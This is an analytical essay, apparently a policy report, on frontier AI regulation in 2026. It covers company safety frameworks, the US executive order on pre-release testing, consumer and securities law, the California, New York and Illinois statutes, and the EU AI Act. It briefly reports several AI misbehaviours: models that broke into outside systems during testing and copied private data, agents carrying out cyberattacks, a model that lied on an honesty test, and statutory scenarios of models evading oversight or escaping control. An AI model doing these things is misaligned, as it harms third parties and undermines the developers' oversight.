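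The signatories had also promised to explain changes to their approach. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) checked whether they did by tracing 710 commitments through twelve revisions of seven developers' frameworks and comparing each material change with the company's own account of the revision. Where a company had published an account, 64% of the changes were "silent", meaning that the account did not show both what had changed and in which direction. If a mention of the general topic counts as disclosure, the figure falls to 30%. Three quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. Companies were less open about weakening a commitment (70% silent) than about strengthening one (52%). Google DeepMind, for instance, had defined one threshold partly by an example, a doubling of the pace of AI research compared with 2020–2024. It removed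 the number and the dates, while its announcement said that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

AI models did the first round of coding and all the reliability checks, and no second person coded the changes independently. The percentages could easily shift by several points, but the pattern held when Zhu used different models. Not every weakening was necessarily a mistake, since some early promises may have been unworkable.

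Most of the direct evidence that companies have broken their commitments is disputed. Gallagher sets out several allegations in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, a campaign group. In August 2025 xAI published a rule against deploying any model that lies more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on the test, and argued that the rule did not cover coding models. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model rated "high" for hacking ability. Critics said that the company's framework required safeguards against misalignment at that level, and OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous. No independent party was responsible for settling either dispute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the effectiveness of safety frameworks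 uncertain, partly because no standardised external audits exist.

### The US executive order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created a voluntary scheme for the government to examine models before release. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave federal agencies 60 days to set it up. They had to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The agencies also had to work with developers to design a framework that lets a company ask whether its model is covered, give the government access to the model, and help choose "trusted partners" who will receive it early.

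The period of access is "up to 30 days" before the company plans to release the model to other trusted partners, and public release may come some time later. The order sets no minimum period. It places new duties only on federal officials and does not require a developer to take part, to do any testing of its own, or to wait for the government's results and act on them. Under section 3, the order does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", and under section 5 it gives nobody a right they could enforce in court.

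The government had considered asking for longer access. A draft from May allowed up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm. Trump called off a planned signing because he did not want to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

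The administration finished the framework by early August but kept it confidential. CBS News points out that neither the government nor the companies have to publish a review's results or even disclose that it took place. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did say that the company had submitted GPT-6 Astra and that the process was "productive". There is a good case for keeping the tests themselves secret, since a developer could train a model to do well on a published test and an attacker could learn from it. Those risks don't justify hiding what the government asks of companies or which of them take part.

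The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises giving the NSA's director the power both to set the threshold and to decide which models meet it. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which do not depend on developers for money, should assess the models first. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks. The review would leave out biological weapons in any case, because the order deals only with cyber capabilities.

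The disclaimer about licensing prevents agencies from using section 3 of the order as authority for a licence, but it does not remove their powers under other laws. The Future of Life Institute reports that the Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 under an export-control directive, within days of the model's public release in June. Developers will remember this when deciding whether to volunteer their next model, so participation is probably less voluntary than the text suggests. However, the power to suspend a model after release does not oblige its developer to assess it beforehand.

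### How voluntary access can be redirected

Because developers choose who gets access to their models, a government can influence that choice. For some time the leading American companies had given the UK's AI Security Institute access to new models before release. On 22 September 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, citing Politico, reports that the White House had asked both companies not to share these models with the British institute until American authorities had tested them. A senior US official described this as the policy for every new frontier model. Anthropic had already withheld Claude Mythos 5.1, released on 1 September, from all organisations outside the United States.

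The British institute still tested GPT-6 Astra before release, and the reported request was about who should go first. But the institute lost access it had come to rely on and had no legal means of objecting.

The companies don't seem to have broken any promise. The Seoul text refers to evaluation by companies' "home governments" and by other bodies that those governments "deem appropriate", so a company that follows the US government's wishes can argue that it is keeping its commitment. If a British statute had required pre-release testing of models sold in the UK, the companies would have had a legal reason to refuse or renegotiate the request.

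A week after those launches, six companies made a further promise to the US government, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes as a single page. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the signatories agreed to monitor models during training and deployment, to have an internal team and an outside auditor check the monitoring, and to have independent board members review the audits. Because the monitoring starts during training, it could catch a model that breaks into outside systems long before its release. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed on 3 December to hire the auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027.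 The accord has no enforcement mechanism. ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that when reporters asked Trump whether it was binding, he said it was "morally" binding.

### Deceptive statements to consumers

The Federal Trade Commission Act forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. To prove deception, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) must show that a company's statement or omission was likely to mislead reasonable consumers, and that it was material, meaning likely to affect their decisions. It does not have to prove that the company intended to deceive anyone or that anyone lost money. Much of American privacy enforcement relies on this rule. Most companies had no general federal duty to publish a privacy policy, but one that published a policy and ignored it had deceived its customers.

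The same reasoning could apply to a safety framework, though less easily. To bring a case over xAI's coding model, the FTC would have to prove that a reasonable reader would understand the honesty rule to cover that model, and that the rule mattered to people choosing a coding tool. Few customers read safety frameworks. The FTC could much more easily prove that an advertisement was material if it claimed that the company tests every model for dangerous capabilities before launch.

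Only the FTC can enforce the federal act, but states have similar laws, many of which let consumers sue. For a first offence under the general prohibition, the FTC usually obtains an order instead of a fine, and the company faces civil penalties if it violates the order. In data-security cases, such orders have required companies to undergo independent assessments for up to 20 years. An AI developer that breaks a promise about testing could therefore come under a binding order to test.

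Regulators have begun to use these powers against AI developers. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that in October 2026 the FTC demanded documents about security incidents, safeguards and some marketing materials. Eight state attorneys general had sued OpenAI under consumer-protection laws the day before. A subpoena only gathers evidence, and the FTC has not publicly accused either company of deception.

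A developer can reduce its legal exposure by promising less. It can say that it "may" run a test, describe its thresholds as provisional, and keep safety claims out of its advertising. But the FTC can also act against unfair practices where no promise was made, if it shows substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh. In 2015 a federal appeals court allowed such a case against the hotel group Wyndham over its poor data security. Applying the same approach to a developer that skipped a risk assessment would be new, particularly if the victims were not the developer's customers.

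### Misleading statements to investors

American securities law forbids false or misleading statements in connection with the sale of shares, including shares in private companies. An investor who sues under the main rule, Rule 10b-5, must prove that:

- the company made a false or misleading statement of fact
- the statement was material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably have considered it important
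- the company knew it was false or was reckless about its truth
- the investor relied on it when buying or selling
- the investor lost money because of it

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can sue without proving that investors relied on a misstatement or lost money. Companies that offer shares to the public face a stricter rule and are liable for material misstatements in the registration document even if they did not know about them.

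Courts are wary of treating corporate ideals as statements of fact. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected a claim by Hewlett-Packard shareholders whose chief executive had broken the company's code of ethics, because such a code sets out aspirations. A statement about a specific safety check is a factual claim. The SEC sued the Brazilian mining company Vale in 2022, alleging that it had obtained unreliable safety certificates for its dams and assured investors that the dams were stable. One of the dams had collapsed in 2019, killing 270 people. Vale paid $55.9 million to settle. A developer that falsely told investors it had completed every test in its framework would be exposed to a similar claim.

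Under securities law, a developer is usually safest saying nothing. The Supreme Court held in *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024) that silence alone does not breach the part of Rule 10b-5 on misleading statements, although a half-truth can. Established public companies also have some protection for forecasts that they accompany with meaningful warnings, so "we plan to test each model" carries less risk than "we test each model". A successful claim compensates only investors, so a hospital that lost its systems to a badly tested model would get nothing from it.

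### Statutes that enforce a company's own policy

California and New York have taken a more direct route by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The state has to prove what the framework required and that the company did not do it, but it does not have to show that a customer was misled or an investor lost money. Stelling and colleagues note that California's fines go up to $1 million per violation, but that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

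A company can avoid liability here by writing a less demanding policy. Shortly before the California statute took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. According to Gallagher, this document defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them, while the more detailed commitments stay in the company's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. Zhu adds that Anthropic has since withdrawn the three earlier versions of the compliance document, so readers cannot check its list of changes. A developer can also amend its framework before releasing a model that would have breached the old one. California requires the developer to publish the new text with a justification within 30 days, but Zhu notes that the justification need not list what changed.

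All three routes make specific commitments riskier for a company. Regulators can hold a developer to a promise to run a particular test at a particular threshold, but they have nothing to enforce against a competitor with a vague policy. Only legislation can correct this, by setting a minimum that applies whatever a company has promised.

### The case for soft law and the case against it

In *Bridging Soft and Hard Law in AI Governance*, the lawyer Marco Pasqua defends soft law as a way of trying out rules before legislators make them binding. Governments and companies can write a code much faster than a parliament can pass a law. They can also get help from people who understand the technology, and revise the code when the technology changes. Pasqua traces requirements in the EU's AI Act to ethics guidelines that an expert group wrote in 2019. The frontier statutes have a similar history.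 When California's legislators required companies to publish a framework, they could build on several that already existed.

The case against soft law is that companies drop a commitment when keeping it becomes expensive. Pasqua concedes that firms may ignore guidelines under commercial pressure. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped their pledges to pause if a model approached a dangerous threshold. In February 2026, as the models were becoming more capable, Anthropic removed its core commitment to pause. The companies can reply that a pause by one developer achieves little. That may be true, but it is also an argument for a rule that binds all of them.

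The leading developers test their models before release and have learned a lot about how to do it. They have been least reliable in keeping promises that would delay a product or let an outsider overrule the company. This suggests leaving test methods to codes that experts can revise quickly, and using statutes to require developers to assess their models, have the assessment independently checked and act on the result. Widespread voluntary testing may also help a court decide what reasonable care requires.

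As a modest first step, Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change to their commitments and state whether it strengthens or weakens them. Anthropic already publishes a marked-up copy with most revisions of its scaling policy, so listing changes evidently takes little effort. However, the company did not publish one for its largest revision, which dropped the commitment to pause.

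## Frontier AI statutes in the United States

California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a statute on frontier models, and the three share a design and much of their wording. A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework, and must publish a summary of its risk assessments by the time it releases a model. None of the statutes sets a level of risk at which the developer must withhold the model.

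The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) take effect on 1 January 2027, but the Illinois act's framework and audit duties do not start until 2028.

### Who has to comply

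All three statutes define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. A common rule of thumb for estimating this total is to multiply the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) by the number of units of text it learns from, and then by six. A model with 500 billion parameters and 34 trillion units of text would just exceed the threshold. The main advantage of this measure is that developers can calculate it before training starts. But it measures size rather than danger, so the statutes don't cover a smaller model that is very good at hacking.

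Most of the duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", whose revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must publish basic facts about each release, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it does not have to produce a framework or publish an assessment. The penalty sections in California and New York cover only large developers, so a smaller company that ignored its duties would face no fine under them. A new company with billions in investment but little revenue could train a leading model and still count as a smaller company.

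The statutes cover "catastrophic risks", meaning foreseeable and material risks that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help from the model with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or the model's escape from the control of its developer or user.

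### How the central mechanism works

The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including the thresholds it uses to recognise a dangerous capability, the safeguards it applies when a model reaches one, its use of outside testers, and its review of assessments when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house.

If a company's framework commits it to test every model for help with biological weapons, and to add a particular filter before releasing any model that scores above a stated level, that commitment is now binding. The state's Attorney General can sue the company for releasing a high-scoring model without the filter, and does not have to prove that anyone was in danger. The company must also publish a "transparency report" that summarises its assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It may not make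 materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, although reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt.

The duty to assess is therefore indirect. No provision requires a developer to run a particular test. A large developer with no assessment to summarise would struggle to comply, but one with a thin assessment might comply. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum notes in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that neither law mandates specific tests, which leaves open how much testing is enough.

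The developer also sets its own thresholds. It can probably forgo outside testers, because the statutes require it only to describe its approach to using them and the extent of their involvement. A substantially modified model needs a new transparency report, but the developer's own framework sets out how it decides whether a modification is substantial enough.

The report is due "before, or concurrently with" release, so a company can publish it on launch day. Outsiders then have no time to read the assessment and object before release. Most companies already publish technical documents with their models on launch day, and the statutes accept those documents as compliance if they contain the required information.

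### Whether any risk is too high for release

These three statutes would not penalise a developer that found its model carried a substantial risk of catastrophe, published that finding accurately and released the model anyway, provided that its framework allowed this. Other laws might penalise it afterwards. If the framework promises to withhold a model above some threshold, that promise becomes a legal bar to release, but the developer wrote the promise and can change it.

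New York and Illinois forbid large developers to deploy a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file with the state. The statement lists owners, addresses and contacts. This requirement works as a register rather than a licence, because the state cannot refuse a statement on the ground that a model is dangerous. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

Legislators in both California and New York had earlier passed bills that limited release. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Before releasing a covered model, or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, a developer would have had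 to assess whether it could cause such harm. The developer could not have done either if an unreasonable risk remained.

A court would have judged the developer's care partly by the quality of its safety protocol, how the protocol compared with those of other developers, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. The protocol would therefore have been evidence of reasonable care, whereas under SB 53 the developer's own document is the standard. The word "care" appears only in SB 53's legislative findings, which state that safety will depend in part on developers "taking due care".

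SB 1047 would also have required outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that several of the largest developers fiercely opposed it. Their best argument was that nobody could know in advance which risks a court would call unreasonable. Manufacturers of cars and medicines face the same uncertainty, but they have decades of accident data and court decisions to guide them. Newsom's veto message objected to a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", as quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of SB 53.

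New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have forbidden a large developer to deploy a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, and then negotiated a compromise with the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores. She signed the original bill on 19 December 2025 and the agreed amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaced the original article with one that contains no "unreasonable risk" test, so the ban never took effect.

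California places a more direct duty to assess risk before release on companies that run companion chatbots for children than on the developers of the frontier models behind them. SB 1119, which Newsom signed in September 2026, covers companion chatbots, which are designed to meet a user's social needs. Before an operator makes a new or substantially modified companion chatbot available to children, it must carry out and document a comprehensive risk assessment and document measures that reasonably mitigate the risks, according to the National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*.

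### Internal use and serious incidents

The statutes go further than most soft law on models that a developer uses only internally. The framework must cover catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model evades the company's oversight. A large developer must also send the state a summary of any such assessment every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The developer chooses that alternative schedule in California, but in New York the state's office must agree to it.

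These summaries are confidential. In California they go to the Office of Emergency Services, which must restrict access to them but has no express duty to review them and no power to stop the use they describe. Three months between summaries is also a long time when staff start using a model on the first day. The statutes don't define internal use, so it is unclear whether testing an unfinished model counts. Anthropic's and OpenAI's break-ins happened during such testing.

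The duty to report a "critical safety incident" would probably not have covered those break-ins either. An incident qualifies if someone dies or is injured because of stolen model weights or a loss of control, if a catastrophic risk materialises, or if a model deceives its own developer to evade monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The deception must also occur outside a test designed to provoke it. Entering a stranger's database and copying private records does not by itself meet any of these conditions.

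### Audits, penalties and enforcement

Of the three states, only Illinois requires an outside audit, starting in 2028. Each year a large developer must hire an independent third party with technical expertise in frontier safety. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted material and reports whether the developer has substantially complied. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

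The auditor checks compliance with the statute, including the developer's compliance with its own framework. The auditor does not have to decide whether a model is safe or the framework adequate, so a company with a vague framework could pass easily. The audit is still an important addition, because in the other two states nobody is assigned to compare what a company did with what it had promised.

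The main differences between the statutes are as follows.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| Summary of risk assessment | By release | By release | By release |
| Internal-use summary | Every three months, or a schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or a schedule the state accepts | Every three months, or a schedule the state accepts |
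| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Yearly |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Registration | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per repeat violation | $1 million, then $3 million per repeat violation |
| Who can sue for the penalty | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |

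In all three states, a danger of imminent death or serious injury shortens the reporting deadline to 24 hours. *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, by Latham & Watkins, is the source for the Illinois penalties.

These fines are small. A company at the revenue threshold would pay at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for one violation in California, and the leading developers are far above the threshold. SB 1047 would have tied its main penalty to the cost of the computing power used in training. A first violation that caused or imminently threatened harm could have drawn a penalty of up to 10% of that cost, or $100 million for a model trained with $1 billion of computing power. The fines in the enacted laws matter mostly because an adverse finding would embarrass the company and might help other claimants.

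Members of the public cannot sue for a breach of these statutes, and New York's expressly excludes such suits. All three laws leave other legal claims intact, so a victim can still sue for negligence. California bars developers from punishing staff who work on serious safety risks for reporting a catastrophic danger or a violation to the authorities. An employee punished for such a report can sue and need only show that the report contributed to the punishment. The developer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. New York's act has no equivalent protection. Illinois has extended its general whistleblower law to any employee who discloses a violation in good faith.

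New York's enforcement office, part of the Department of Financial Services, can make rules to implement the act and may add reporting and publication requirements, a power that California lacks. The office could therefore demand more informative assessments without new legislation, but the act gives it no comparable authority to decide which risks are acceptable.

### The first year of SB 53

It is hard to tell how well SB 53 has worked, partly because it exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from California's public records law. The public can see the frameworks and transparency reports, but the Office of Emergency Services will not start publishing anonymised figures on incidents until 1 January 2027, when the Attorney General must also begin to report on whistleblower disclosures.

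The best-known alleged breach of SB 53 concerns OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, which the company released about a month after the law took effect. If critics have read OpenAI's framework correctly, the release violated the law, but the Attorney General would have to persuade a court of that reading.

The break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 put more pressure on the law than any dispute over its wording. In August OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, asked California to strengthen SB 53. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, it wanted the law to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI's own models had done this to Hugging Face.

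On 9 September Governor Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors. SB 813 lets the state recognise independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 requires auditors to register and sets standards for their independence. Neither law requires developers to be audited, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* points out, but an audit can help a company limit its liability. Nine days later he ordered state agencies to recommend stronger rules, some of them similar to those he vetoed in 2024.

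In November Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes the suit as an attempt to hold the company legally responsible for cyberattacks that its agents carried out. Such a case concerns liability for harm already done, whereas a claim under SB 53 can succeed before any harm occurs.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, is the fullest guide to implementing SB 53. It treats the law as a way to produce evidence. Companies, which have most of the expertise, design and disclose their own risk management, and public bodies check those disclosures. The report urges California to strengthen the organisations that evaluate models, make sure enough information about serious incidents reaches the government, and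 prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. It also stresses that early choices about which companies the law should cover, how detailed a framework should be and how officials should sort incident reports will shape practice for years.

Since working on the report, one contributor has joined the Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and a member of the report's advisory group has joined OpenAI. Expertise in frontier AI policy is scarce enough that regulators, companies and critics often recruit the same people, which matters when any of them vouches for the others.

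### Disclosure rules or something stronger

The case for transparency rules rests on how little is known about which measures work. Singer and colleagues describe a dilemma in which early rules may entrench ineffective measures, while waiting leaves the public exposed. Disclosure is an easy way to learn which tests are informative before a legislature makes them compulsory. It also spares legislators from writing technical standards that could be out of date by the next generation of models.

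Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The text of SB 53 supports this objection, since it sets out in some detail how developers are to be trusted but leaves most verification to whoever notices a problem. Even Newsom, whom the group quotes, said that the law "does a little, not enough".

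His administration has since proposed much more in the report *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, dated 16 November 2026. The report recommends that the state set baseline standards and that companies undergo independent testing and verification during training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Licensed verifiers would turn the standards into tests and give regulators their unredacted findings. Companies would report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and the state could limit the use of AI to design its successors.

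The report also proposes a power to halt a model. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, relaying the Anadolu agency, explains that officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing control. The order would take effect immediately, the developer could challenge it in court, and the state would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat. This would create a duty to act only when the danger is close, and would not replace a decision about risk before release.

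Compulsory outside testing would raise the question of who pays the testers. Evaluators sign contracts with the companies they evaluate. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, warns in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) that this can create a conflict of interest. According to CalMatters, a METR staff member told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories. The Illinois ban on fees that depend on the result does not solve this, because a disappointed client can hire someone else the following year. California's panel suggests that the state consider assigning the auditors itself, which would remove the most obvious pressure.

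The events of 2026 have weakened the case for waiting to set rules, at least on containment. Lawmakers don't need another year of disclosures to know that a developer should check the internet connection before testing a model's hacking abilities. There is much less evidence on how much biological risk should block a release, or which test would measure it. A statute could reasonably set containment rules now and leave more of the decisions about biological risk to independent evaluators, under a general duty of care.

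All this needs legislation. California's legislators return on 7 December 2026, and a new governor, Xavier Becerra, will soon succeed Newsom. Going further has public support. Roughly three in four Californians surveyed by Carnegie in spring 2026 said the government should require testing of advanced models, according to Jefferson Public Radio.

### The federal campaign against state laws

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state regulation of AI. It directed the Attorney General to create a task force to challenge state laws in court, told the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered onerous, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that had them. It also called for legislation setting a single national policy.

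An executive order cannot repeal a state statute. Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, requires an act of Congress or a regulation that Congress has authorised. SB 53 took effect three weeks after the order and is still in force. Its author, state senator Scott Wiener, called it "outrageous" for the federal government to pass no law and tell the states to pass none either (Broadband Breakfast, *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*, 2026). But the order gives the government's lawyers a reason to look for constitutional weaknesses, and they are likely to look in two places.

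### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), courts are fairly tolerant of rules that require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its products. They are much stricter with laws that make a company express an opinion on a contested matter.

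Two 2024 decisions by the federal appeals court that covers California could support a First Amendment challenge to SB 53. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the court held that a law probably violated the First Amendment by requiring online businesses to report on whether their services might expose children to harmful content and plan how to reduce the risk. It reasoned that the requirement made companies give opinions about harm and used them to police lawful content. The court reached this conclusion even though businesses had to give the reports only to the state, on request. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the same court blocked a requirement that social media companies report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech.

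A developer could argue that a published assessment of catastrophic risk is likewise a compelled opinion on a controversial subject. California would answer that the report concerns the safety of the company's own product, and that the danger comes from weapons and computer intrusions, not from what people may lawfully read. This answer is good for test results, such as how often a model completed a simulated attack, because they are facts. Whether the remaining risk is catastrophic is closer to an opinion, so that part of the report is more vulnerable to the challenge. The states are helped by letting companies choose their own thresholds and methods, since no company then has to adopt the government's view of AI.

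The law's light-touch approach may therefore have made it more vulnerable in court. Disclosure rules are easier to pass but invite a First Amendment challenge. A statute that required developers to run tests and install safeguards would mainly regulate conduct, which courts generally allow legislatures to regulate more than speech.

### Interstate commerce

The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states, and courts infer from this that a state may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses or excessively burden interstate trade. A frontier model is a single product for the whole country, so a developer that changes its testing because of California law also changes it for customers in Texas.

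Large effects in other states do not alone make a state law invalid. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the affected farms were in other states. The Court refused to treat every law with such effects as presumptively unconstitutional. California's SB 53 applies equally to developers from any state. New York has been more careful and covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. Gluck notes that California's law has no such limit.

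A challenger could still argue that the burden on trade clearly exceeds the local benefit. That argument looks weak at present because one framework can largely satisfy all three laws, and the leading developers were publishing frameworks before any law required them. It would be stronger if states required different tests, or if one state ordered a shutdown that made a model unavailable to users everywhere. California's latest proposals would raise questions about the limits of state power that SB 53 does not.

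### What Congress could change

Congress could preempt the state laws entirely. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill, so broad preemption with nothing in its place has had little support in the Senate. Preemption attached to a federal safety law would be easier to defend. Wiener has said that SB 53 would make a good national standard, while Americans for Responsible Innovation fears that adopting it nationally would make a first step the final rule.

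The states have partly prepared for federal rules. California and New York can let a developer report incidents under an equivalent federal scheme instead of their own. Illinois would accept compliance with federal rules in place of its whole act, but only if those rules also required independent audits at least equivalent to those Illinois requires. None of these clauses would prevent a federal statute from displacing the state laws.

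Neither the American AI Security Act nor the FRONTIER Act, which was redrafted in November 2026, has become law. The American AI Security Act would require government review before release. No state statute requires this, and the existing federal early-access scheme is voluntary. How much the requirement would add depends on what happens if a model does badly in the review. If the developer must wait for approval, the review is a licence, and officials decide which risks are acceptable. If the developer must only submit the model and wait for a fixed period, it still decides whether to release the model, but the government learns about the danger in time to use whatever other powers it has.

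The scope of any preemption clause would matter just as much. The current voluntary scheme tests models only for hacking ability. If Congress made that kind of review compulsory and displaced all state laws on frontier models, developers would have to submit to one set of federal tests but would no longer have to publish what they know about the risks of biological weapons and loss of control.

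## The EU AI Act and the laws of South Korea and China

The American statutes leave each developer to decide how thoroughly it tests a model. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to evaluate them and to assess and reduce their risks. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover for a breach, but the developer still decides whether to release the model. South Korea imposes a similar duty with much weaker penalties. China requires companies to register most public generative AI services with the state.

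### Which models and developers the EU rules cover

The Act calls a developer a "provider" and imposes its strictest duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the Act as it now stands. Under article 51, a model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission designates it as equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The EU sets no minimum revenue.

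According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer should estimate a model's total training compute before the main training run begins, and must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold. The Commission may therefore hear about a model months before its release. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, but it has to supply the evidence and comply in the meantime. It can't base this argument on its safeguards, because the model still has the risks they are meant to control.

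Under article 2, the duty applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. A developer does this when it first supplies the model, free or for payment, for distribution or use in the EU as part of a commercial activity. Online access and downloads both count. A Californian company that offers its model to customers in France therefore has the same duties as a French one, and must also appoint a representative in the EU before it does so. It can avoid these duties only by keeping the model out of the EU. Publishing a model under an open-source licence does not exempt its developer from the rules on systemic risk.

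### What article 55 requires

Developers of models with systemic risk have four duties under article 55. They must:

- evaluate the model using standardised methods that reflect the state of the art, including documented adversarial testing
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, including risks from the model's development
- record serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models
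- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks

This combines a duty to assess with a duty to act. The article sets no deadline for the assessment. Recital 114, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, mentions evaluation "in particular prior to its first placing on the market", but recitals only help courts interpret the binding text. The Commission's guidelines describe a continuous duty, with more thorough work before key decisions. A developer that released a model without any assessment would almost certainly be in breach. The Code of Practice contains the precise deadlines.

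### The Code of Practice step by step

Independent experts drafted the code after consulting companies, researchers and campaign groups, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Companies that sign its chapter on systemic risk, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), first adopt a safety framework, then take each model through five steps.

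**Identifying the risks.** Every signatory must consider four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- loss of human control over the model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour

It must also look for others, such as threats to infrastructure or democratic processes, and write scenarios showing how each could lead to harm.

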